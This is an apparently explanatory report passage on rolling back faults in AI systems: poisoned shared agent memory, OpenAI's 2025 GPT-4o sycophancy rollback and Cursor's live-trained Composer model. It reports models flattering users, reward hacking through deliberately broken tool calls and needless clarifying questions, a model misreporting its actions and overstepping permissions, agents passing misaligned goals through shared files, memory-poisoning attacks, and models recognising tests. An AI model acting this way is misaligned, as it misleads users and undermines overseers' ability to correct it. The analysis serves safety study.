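Deleting a bad record isn't enough if the agent has already used it to write others. Suppose a retailer's support agent has a single memory store shared by 200 employees, with 600 records numbered in the order the agent wrote them. Record 361 reads "customers have 90 days to return goods". The employee who prompted it was talking about one wholesale client, and all other customers have 30 days.

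Suppose first that the software logs which records each task reads and writes. A manager notices that the agent accepted a return after 70 days.

1. She looks up that task in the log. It read three records, and when she checks them she finds that 361 is wrong.
2. She searches for every task that read record 361 and finds 40.
3. Those 40 tasks wrote 12 new records. Another 25 tasks read at least one of the 12, and they wrote 3 more. No task has read those 3 yet, so the search stops there, with 16 suspect records and 65 suspect tasks.
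4. She deletes record 361 and has the agent redo the work behind the other 15, oldest first, without it. Nine records come out the same, so she keeps them. Six come out differently, and she replaces them with the new versions.

She also has a list of 65 tasks whose customers may need a correction.

Now suppose the store contains only text. The manager searches for "90 days" and finds record 361 and five others that repeat the phrase. The other ten derived records don't contain it. One might read "accept the spring coat return", which looks normal. She could read the remaining 594 records, but at five minutes each that would take nearly 50 hours, and she still might not recognise the ten. Or she could restore a backup from just before record 361, which would remove all 16 bad or suspect records but also 224 sound ones. With either method, she still wouldn't know which customers received wrong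 answers.

Even a good log is only a guide to which tasks a record influenced. Many of the 40 tasks may have retrieved record 361 without using it, so the manager has the work redone instead of deleting everything on the list. This reverses the earlier comparison between S and S⁺. To do it properly, she needs the store as it stood at the time of each task, minus the bad record, so the software has to keep old versions. She may also have to repeat some tasks, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

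The log can miss influence too. An employee might read the wrong return period in an answer and later repeat it to the agent in her own words, and the log would then list her as the source. Summaries can also obscure the source. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for content that a summary transforms and an agent later reuses. A search for the original wording would not find this content, and the only reliable link to the source is a record of what the summariser read.

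Yang and colleagues suggest tagging each record with the user, task and scope it came from, but they didn't test this. Their experiments stop after one step, from a source conversation to a later task. In a live system the agent would also save the contaminated answer, so the total damage could be greater than they measured.

### Labels, filters and quarantine

Provenance labels help with cleanup, but showing them to the model doesn't prevent one user's data from affecting another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see other people's preferences, each labelled with the user it came from. For service tasks, the setup marked the current user's preferences as authoritative and everyone else's as weak hints. The agents still made mistakes such as applying one user's preference for business-class flights, or for a hot drink, to another user. In programming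 tasks, they adopted another user's naming convention and broke the current user's rule, although their instructions explicitly prohibited this. A language model judged each candidate case three times, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the problem appeared in several models.

Those labels left the decision to the model, but an access rule in the software can prevent the model from receiving the text at all. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, in which agents disclosed one user's information to another because the software searched everyone's entries together. Splitting the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before passing it to the model could each block this. The users were synthetic, but the result should carry over to real ones, since a filter by owner works regardless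 of what the records are about, as long as the owner field is correct.

Separating users completely also removes the benefit of sharing, so most teams will want users to share some records. Ding and colleagues propose that writing to a shared store may preserve or narrow a record's scope, but must never silently widen it. If an agent combines a note that only Ana may read with a note that her whole team may read, only Ana should be able to read the result. A person can still decide to share it with the team, as Snowflake's reviewer did in approving the rule about test orders.

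Permissions would not have prevented the error in the hospital example, because both users were allowed to see the lab-test record and it contained no secret. The agent went wrong because it used the record to answer the second user's question, to which it didn't apply. To prevent this, the record would need to state when it holds ("for the clinical dashboard only"), and the agent would have to respect that condition. The labelling experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would.

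Another approach is to quarantine text from doubtful sources. *I ran 22 memory-poisoning attacks against my AI agents' shared memory*, by the developer calasdansketch, describes Monomem, a tool that lets several coding agents share notes. In the developer's own test, 2 of 22 attacks got through. A later version added a stamp for outside content. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a web page, Monomem stamps the summary of that session and keeps the summary's text out of the briefing that opens the next session. Monomem bases the stamp on information from the Claude Code software rather than from the model, so an agent that has been tricked can't remove it.

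The stamp doesn't help if an agent rewrites the outside text in its own words and saves it as an ordinary note. By mid-November 2026 the test had grown to 26 attacks, and two still succeeded. This is modest evidence, since the developer chose the attacks and the tool serves one person's agents rather than many users. The remaining weakness is another case of memory laundering. Monomem also makes a daily backup, which allows a simple form of rollback, but restoring it can lose up to a day's good notes.

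### Could values spread through shared memory?

So far the bad records have contained facts, preferences and procedures. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that goals and values could also spread between running copies of a model through shared memory.

The argument starts from how little contact instances have today. For one to influence another, a person usually has to carry the text across. Some chatbot personas, for example, have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona elsewhere. Agents that learn on the job will probably share memories directly, because it would be inefficient for each to learn everything alone. Several Claude Code agents reading one file of project notes are an early example. An instance that reached a conclusion about its own goals could then save it where the others would read it.

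The post's main reason for concern comes from the researcher Alex Mallen. An instance whose values include having long-term influence has a particular reason to pass those values on, because future instances that share them will help bring that influence about. Most other values give no such reason, so values that include long-term influence should be over-represented among those that spread. Mallen thinks most of these influence-seeking values are dangerous.

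Some evidence supports the claim that goals can travel between agents. The survey that covers MemLeak also describes 2026 experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. This suggests that an operator has to control every place where agents can both read and write. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would acquire such a goal in normal work, since the researchers supplied it. Mallen's claim about which values spread still rests mostly on argument.

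The post considers the risks much more severe if the updates are unreadable and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If agents store what they learn as text, a filter can examine what they kept, and an operator can remove the memories to return to the tested model. The post also considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, although it expects open-source versions once the technique is common.

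Filtering probably works better on an openly stated goal than on a habit. A monitor should be able to flag a note that urges future instances to resist correction. A hundred notes that each favour being slightly pushier with customers would be harder to catch, for the same reason that nobody would flag the note about lab cultures.

The post acknowledges that text also makes agents easier to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, someone can copy the files and start another agent with them without stealing the model's weights, and so can the agent itself if it has the necessary access. The post still treats unreadable shared memories as a bigger concern than agents that copy themselves this way. But an operator who finds a bad record in the shared store can't delete it from copies outside the operator's control, which are as far out of reach as the messages Scatter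 Lab left on GitHub.

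## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: returning every user to an earlier model

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, with a new version trained partly on users' feedback. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began restoring the previous one three days after finishing the release. The new weights produced every answer the default model gave, in a product with 500 million weekly users, whereas a bad record in a shared memory store reaches only the people whose questions retrieve it. The reversal was still quick, because OpenAI had kept the old weights and could put them back without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

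### How users' votes changed the model

OpenAI collected users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on GPT-4o's answers, used them to train a new version, tested it and released it to everyone. The votes did not change the weights of the version already in use. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When preparing an update, the company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single model.

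The model first learns to imitate example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct and safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects the result as much as the choice of signals does.

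The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also included fresher data and changes meant to make better use of feedback and memory. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Some invented numbers help to explain how changes that each look harmless can do this in combination. Suppose an answer's score is

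(1 − v) × p + v × u

where p is its rating on the primary signal, u is how much users approve of it, and v is the share of the score that depends on approval. An honest answer has p = 0.8 and u = 0.4, and a flattering one has p = 0.5 and u = 0.9. The honest answer then scores 0.8 − 0.4v and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4v, so flattery wins once v exceeds 0.375.

Suppose v starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.15. With any one change, the honest answer beats the flattering one 0.74 to 0.56, and with any two it still wins 0.68 to 0.62. With all three, v is 0.45 and the flattering answer wins 0.68 to 0.62. Testing each change alone would reveal no problem. Leaving out any one of the three would have prevented the problem, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

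Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

### Why the tests missed it

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and picked a handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

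The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning, saying that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

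The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in such tests, among other things, and it had just trained the model to earn better feedback. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would be expected to do well. The testers who talked to HH at length judged it by a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

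### A new prompt on Sunday, old weights on Monday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the model. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT puts before every conversation. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

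Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after Sunday's change. The old prompt included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", which OpenAI replaced with an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line didn't cause the sycophancy, although an employee had at first blamed the old prompt and the change in wording made that plausible.

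The prompt change was well suited to an emergency because it needed no training or new model, anyone at OpenAI could see exactly what had changed, and deleting the new sentences would have undone it. But the tendency to flatter was still in the weights, and the new instruction only worked against it. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm but has not published measurements.

A prompt edit changes specific text, but its effects can spread beyond the behavior it targets. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt to make the model less wordy. The line concerned only length, and it allowed longer final answers when a task required more detail. Anthropic removed it four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

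Rolling back the weights was slower and removed everything HH had added, including the flattery. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better judgment about when to save a memory, and users lost those improvements too. OpenAI could not remove the sycophancy from the finished weights and leave the rest, for the same reason that subtracting one lesson failed in the single-weight model described earlier.

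OpenAI also hadn't established a single cause when it decided to revert on Sunday. Its teams met on Monday to work out what had happened, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they found the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more tentative on 2 May, when its early assessment was that each of several changes may have contributed. Even if the company had been certain of the cause on Sunday, it would still have had to train and test another version without it. A rollback doesn't require a diagnosis, which is its great advantage when hundreds of millions of people are using the faulty model.

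Training a corrected version can also bring new faults. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The update changed length and tone together, so the loss of accuracy may have little to do with removing flattery.

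### What a whole-model rollback requires

To return every user to an earlier model, a developer needs a saved copy of that model, software that can still run it, and enough computing capacity to serve it to everyone. Because OpenAI switched free users before paying ones, it must have run both versions at once for part of the changeover. A company that replaces its models regularly can manage this, but it has to keep the old version ready to return to service at short notice.

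Somebody also has to notice the fault. HH's flattery was so obvious that users posted screenshots within days, but OpenAI didn't act until Sunday. A fault that affected one user in ten thousand, or made answers slightly worse, could last much longer. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered a setting that controls how long GPT-5.2 spends on difficult questions. The repair was trivial, but OpenAI didn't make it until 4 February, 25 days later, by which time the fault had lasted five times as long as HH.

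A rollback also needs an acceptable earlier version. OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March, which was itself sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained during the incident that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, though he said they had some very good parts. OpenAI didn't go back further because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

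The rollback removed the worst version, but the problem had begun earlier, which is the main reason not to treat the rollback as a complete success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They don't say which version each person was using. But HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, was in use for less than a week, and they describe harmful conversations throughout that spring and summer, so many of these people were probably talking to a version that OpenAI had chosen to keep.

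OpenAI faced the choice again in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users missed the old model badly, and within days OpenAI offered it again to paying subscribers, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* describes. Offering both models let OpenAI keep GPT-5's improvements, but it also gave people back the more flattering one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users could no longer return to it there, even if the company had kept the model's files.

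### Later reversals

OpenAI rolled back another released model on 6 June 2025. Less than a week earlier, it had deployed a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with changes intended to improve the length of its responses. Automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags, so OpenAI didn't have to rely on users noticing a change in personality. The release notes cover the rollback in one sentence, so it's unclear what the flagged content was or how many people saw it.

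Other reversals didn't change the model's weights. In August 2025, Anthropic restored earlier serving software for Claude Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours of degraded answers, according to Willison's *Claude degraded quality*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists the line about length in Claude Code's prompt as one of three changes that the company identified in spring 2026, after about a month of complaints. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline in quality. Once Anthropic found them, it could fix each one separately, which OpenAI couldn't do with the changes it had trained into HH.

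Stopping a faulty model before release is better still. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI therefore didn't have to move public users back to an older model or repair the effects of advice and actions from a public release.

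### What the rollback left in place

Once OpenAI restored the old weights, GPT-4o's next answer came from the old model, but the rollback didn't undo what people had already done with HH's answers. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. There is no record of what happened to that person afterwards. OpenAI doesn't mention trying to contact people who had received bad advice in either of its reports on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer one that followed.

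Saved memories are a less visible problem. They aren't part of the weights, so changing the model shouldn't delete them. If HH saved that a user had a brilliant plan for a business, the restored model could read this in June and treat it as established. Nobody has documented such a case from those five days. It is an inference from how the product works, but a plausible one, because the update had changed when GPT-4o saved memories and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company could have searched for entries saved between 24 and 29 April, but users switched versions at different times, so it would also have needed a record of which version wrote each entry. Old chats could also have carried over HH's flattery, since a user who continued a conversation from that weekend would have given it to the restored model as input.

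Like restoring a memory store, restoring old weights doesn't reverse actions a model has already taken in outside systems. This too is general reasoning, since OpenAI reports no such actions by the faulty GPT-4o. The limit matters more for recent models than for GPT-4o, which mostly gave people text to read. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used external tools even when this might be unsafe. If OpenAI had released it and then rolled it back, the rollback would have stopped further actions but not reversed earlier ones.

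A learned habit can also pass to other models if a developer trains them on the faulty model's outputs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used any of HH's answers this way, but *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the process for another habit, in which the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user selected it, and the reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

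The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of the creatures in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mentions fell in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention them.

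## Cursor's Composer: new weights from user behaviour every few hours

OpenAI updated GPT-4o every couple of months, so the version before a bad update was recent and familiar. The code editor Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on what programmers did with the model's output, and could release new weights several times a day. When this training produced bad behaviour, Cursor changed the reward and kept training. It has not reported reverting to an earlier version.

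### How the loop worked

Cursor first tried this on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. That works out to about 25 to 33 million requests per checkpoint.

Jain explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

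0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying quiet unless p is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also took account of the suggestion's size, among other things. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the gain was mostly in bad suggestions they no longer saw.

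Composer does longer jobs, such as reading files, running commands and changing code across a project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it (RL is reinforcement learning):

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
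3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

One cycle took about five hours. Cursor needed to release each version quickly because this kind of training works best on-policy, meaning that the data come from the same model that is being trained. Once the weights change, users' reactions to the old version become a less reliable guide to improving the new one.

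In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These figures come from Cursor, which published them without sample sizes or test lengths, and nobody outside the company has checked them. They are modest enough to be believable, but a company has little reason to publicise any measures that got worse.

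Cursor released these checkpoints behind Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model. A bad lesson could therefore reach anyone whose request Auto sent to Composer. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would presumably confine some bad lessons to one customer.

### Whether the loop still runs

There is no public confirmation that Cursor still updates Composer's weights from user behaviour every few hours. In August 2026, its Composer page still described, in the present tense, shipping an improved checkpoint multiple times a day. But that line seems to summarise the March post and may just have been left up. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's May announcement of a new version, covers several training methods but doesn't mention this one.

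Cursor has since moved to other models. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that on 8 July Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 and added a page for Grok 4.5, which it had trained with SpaceXAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). By early November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, no longer included Composer. On 30 November the editor became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

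SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the model was trained with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, which sounds like ordinary training before release. The Composer loop has probably ended or shrunk along with Composer, though SpaceXAI could be running a similar loop on Grok without announcing it.

### Two habits that Composer learned

Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from the live loop.

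Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must be in a valid format. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call, so these calls never brought a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

It may seem odd that a model could learn something from examples that its trainers discarded. The formula that Jain gives for Tab's training suggests how:

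∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J(θ) is the average reward, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. E is an average over many examples, and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights. A failed attempt has a negative R, so training makes attempts less likely in similar situations. A broken call is discarded, so it adds nothing to the average. But the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so as attempts become rarer, broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them.

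Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. An attempt with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher average score.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

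Cursor deliberately gave Tab zero reward for doing nothing so that the model would learn when to stay quiet, but a similar gap in Composer's reward was a bug. An engineer could not have told the intended behaviour from the unintended one by looking at the changed weights. Reading individual conversations might not have helped much either, because each question could look sensible by itself and the problem was visible only in the overall rate.

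Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This seems right for faults that annoy people. But a programmer who unknowingly keeps an edit with a security hole won't complain, and the training loop would count the edit as a success. GPT-4o's flattery went uncorrected for the same reason, because the people giving feedback liked it.

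### Repair by further training

Cursor usually seems to deal with unwanted behaviour by changing the reward and continuing to train. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach before release. During that training run, the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and the team occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviour.

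When a model keeps learning from users, its developer has to fix a faulty reward whether or not they also restore an old checkpoint. If Cursor had restored an old Composer checkpoint but kept the faulty reward, continued training would probably have produced the same habit again. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o and leave it alone because the model in use wasn't learning from votes.

Continuing to train the model is better than rolling it back if the cause of the fault is clear and the fault does little harm while the repair takes effect. Both of Composer's habits meet these conditions fairly well. An unnecessary question wastes some of a programmer's time, and a broken tool call is visible in the session record. With continued training, users also keep whatever else the model has learned in the meantime.

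Further training is a poor way to fix a dangerous fault. If each five-hour cycle removed a tenth of the remaining fault, removing nine tenths of it would take 22 cycles, or between four and five days. That is tolerable if the model asks needless questions, but not if it has started deleting files. In that case Cursor should first restore an older checkpoint to stop the harm, then correct the reward and resume training from that checkpoint. A rollback also helps when nobody knows the cause, since developers need to know what to correct before they can train the fault away.

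Cursor has developed a more precise way to repair individual mistakes. The reward for a whole task is a weak signal about any one mistake, because a single bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the outcome. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools at the point where the model had called one that didn't exist. With the hint, the model gave more probability to valid tools. Cursor then trained the model to match those probabilities at that point without the hint.

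Targeting the training this narrowly should reduce side effects, but it can't rule them out. Repairing a model also doesn't return it to a known state. Unlike a restored checkpoint, whose behaviour in use is already on record, a model that has learned a bad habit and then a correction is a new model, and its developers have to find out how it behaves. The habit may survive in situations that the new reward rarely covers. Jackson and colleagues published a chart of Composer's edit rate over time, which is reasonable evidence about the clarifying questions, but they gave no comparable figures for broken tool calls.

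### Sixty-seven checkpoints back

With a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, a fault found after two weeks may have begun about 67 checkpoints earlier. For Tab, which gets a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, it would be 168 to 224 checkpoints. Restoring the checkpoint from before the fault would also discard two weeks of sound learning from users who had nothing to do with the fault.

Keeping that many checkpoints shouldn't take much storage. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so a full copy takes about a terabyte at one byte per weight. During training before release, Cursor sent only the differences between successive versions, which compressed to a few gigabytes each. If the live loop produced differences of similar size, 67 of them at 5 gigabytes each would take 335 gigabytes, less than one full copy. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long Cursor kept old checkpoints from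 the live loop.

Finding the right checkpoint can also be quick if the fault appeared suddenly and then stayed. An engineer can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes at most seven tests for 67 checkpoints. But the clarifying questions probably increased gradually as the edit rate fell. There would then be no first bad checkpoint, and someone would have to decide how many needless questions are too many.

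The lost learning is hard to recover. Cursor could keep two weeks of user data and train the restored checkpoint on it with a corrected reward, but the data would be off-policy because those users were reacting to the discarded versions. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes progress harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The restored model would largely have to relearn from live users.

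The same problem affects the removal of one person's contribution. In the one-weight example, retraining an earlier checkpoint on everyone else's data worked. In a live loop, though, one user's feedback on Monday changes the model that everyone else reacts to on Tuesday, so it slightly affects their data too. Retraining without that user's records therefore doesn't recreate the model that would have resulted if they had never contributed.

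Cursor hasn't published a method for removing one user's contribution, or a limit on how much one user can change the weights. Large batches help because an ordinary programmer supplies a tiny share of several billion tokens, but they may not protect against someone who deliberately supplies a lot of unusual feedback. Google sets an explicit limit on each user's influence in its keyboard app, Gboard, as a later section describes.

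How much two weeks of learning is worth depends on the product. If the gains in the A/B tests are typical, rolling Composer back that far would make its edits a couple of per cent less likely to survive, which is a small loss if it removes a serious problem. The rollback would undo 67 releases, but the model may have learned little between them.

Individual users had less choice than the company over which Composer they ran. In a Cursor forum thread, *Setting model to composer 2 in automations always fall back*, a user reported that automated jobs set to Composer 2 kept switching to Composer 2.5. A reply explained that Composer 2 was deprecated and that the software silently rewrote the setting when the user saved it. Restoring an old Composer also wouldn't change other models that had learned from the same data. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5* page, that model's training included trillions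 of tokens of Cursor data. If that data included sessions with a faulty Composer, Grok could have learned some of the faulty model's habits.

### Do evaluations expire?

Two months before the Composer post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argued that learning in deployment undermines safety testing. Developers and government institutes currently test a fixed model, M, and write a report on it. The report is useful because the public also gets M. If the model learns from its users, the public gets M′, then M″, and the report describes a model that is no longer in use.

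The group imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Even if nobody attacks it, CodeBot might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers with a legitimate interest in them. It might also learn that people who push back on a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less. And it might learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously in tests than elsewhere.

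Cursor followed the usual sequence of training, testing and releasing a Composer checkpoint, but did it very fast. For the next few hours, people used the model that Cursor had tested. This avoids the simplest version of the problem, in which a model is updated in the middle of a conversation without being tested.

But the tests had to fit inside a five-hour cycle, which leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing in which OpenAI's staff sensed that something was off about GPT-4o. An outside evaluator who needs two weeks would report on a model 67 releases old. Frequent releases also make it more likely that a rare mistake gets through. If one release in a hundred had a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such release in two weeks would be about 49%.

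Small changes can also add up without failing a test. Suppose Composer makes an edit in 80% of its responses, that rate falls by 0.3 percentage points with each release, and Cursor blocks any checkpoint that is more than one point below the last. Every checkpoint would pass, but after 67 of them the rate would be about 60%. Jackson and colleagues say the tests check whether the new version is worse than the previous one, so the clarifying questions may have got through in a similar way.

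The choice of tests is another limitation. Besides CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, handling interruptions, and not making edits when the user has only asked a question. A model that edits too little could do very well on the last of these. None of the listed tests covers refusing dangerous requests, the behaviour that most concerns the Oxford group. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn to recognise a formal test, although he was talking about training environments, not safety tests.

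The group proposes several remedies but acknowledges that none is fully developed. A drift limit is probably the most useful for a product like Composer. It would require a new evaluation once the model had moved a set distance from the version evaluators tested. In the example above, a one-point limit measured from the original 80% would stop the fourth release, when the total fall reached 1.2 points. Someone still has to choose what to measure, because a limit on average behaviour could miss a large change that affects only rare requests.

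The group also wants developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learned from deployment. A log that linked each checkpoint to its data, reward function and test results would make faults much easier to trace. But because of entanglement, developers couldn't use it to tell which users' data had caused a habit.

Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn in use. Cursor instead adjusted all the weights in every cycle. Separation would offer the strongest protection if it worked, but nobody knows how to gather a large model's safety behaviour into one part, and changes elsewhere could still affect how that part behaves. Finally, the group suggests continuous certification, in which regulators watch the model's behaviour as it changes. That seems excessive for a code editor but easier to justify for a system that could help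 someone build a weapon.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators already have a procedure for AI products that change after approval. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of a device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. In the plan, the maker describes the updates it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the updates' benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new application if it follows the plan.

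The maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the updated version to find at least as many strokes as the original on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The maker wouldn't release an update that failed. The plan also has to state whether every hospital will get the same update or versions will differ by site, so the FDA knows the possible blast radius of each change in advance.

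Cursor decided in advance how it would reward Composer, but not which behaviours could change or by how much. If its tests found no regressions, it could release any change that earned more reward. This is reasonable for a coding tool, because programmers can review its edits, and an FDA-style application would be far too slow for a model that changes every five hours. But Cursor could still set its own limits in advance, without a regulator. It already tracked Composer's edit rate, and it could have specified how far that rate could move from a fixed version's before releases had to stop.

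Such a plan works only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure. A limit on the edit rate would probably have caught the clarifying questions early, but few people would have thought to set one for deliberately broken tool calls before Composer started making them.

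## One user's votes changing a model's answers for everyone

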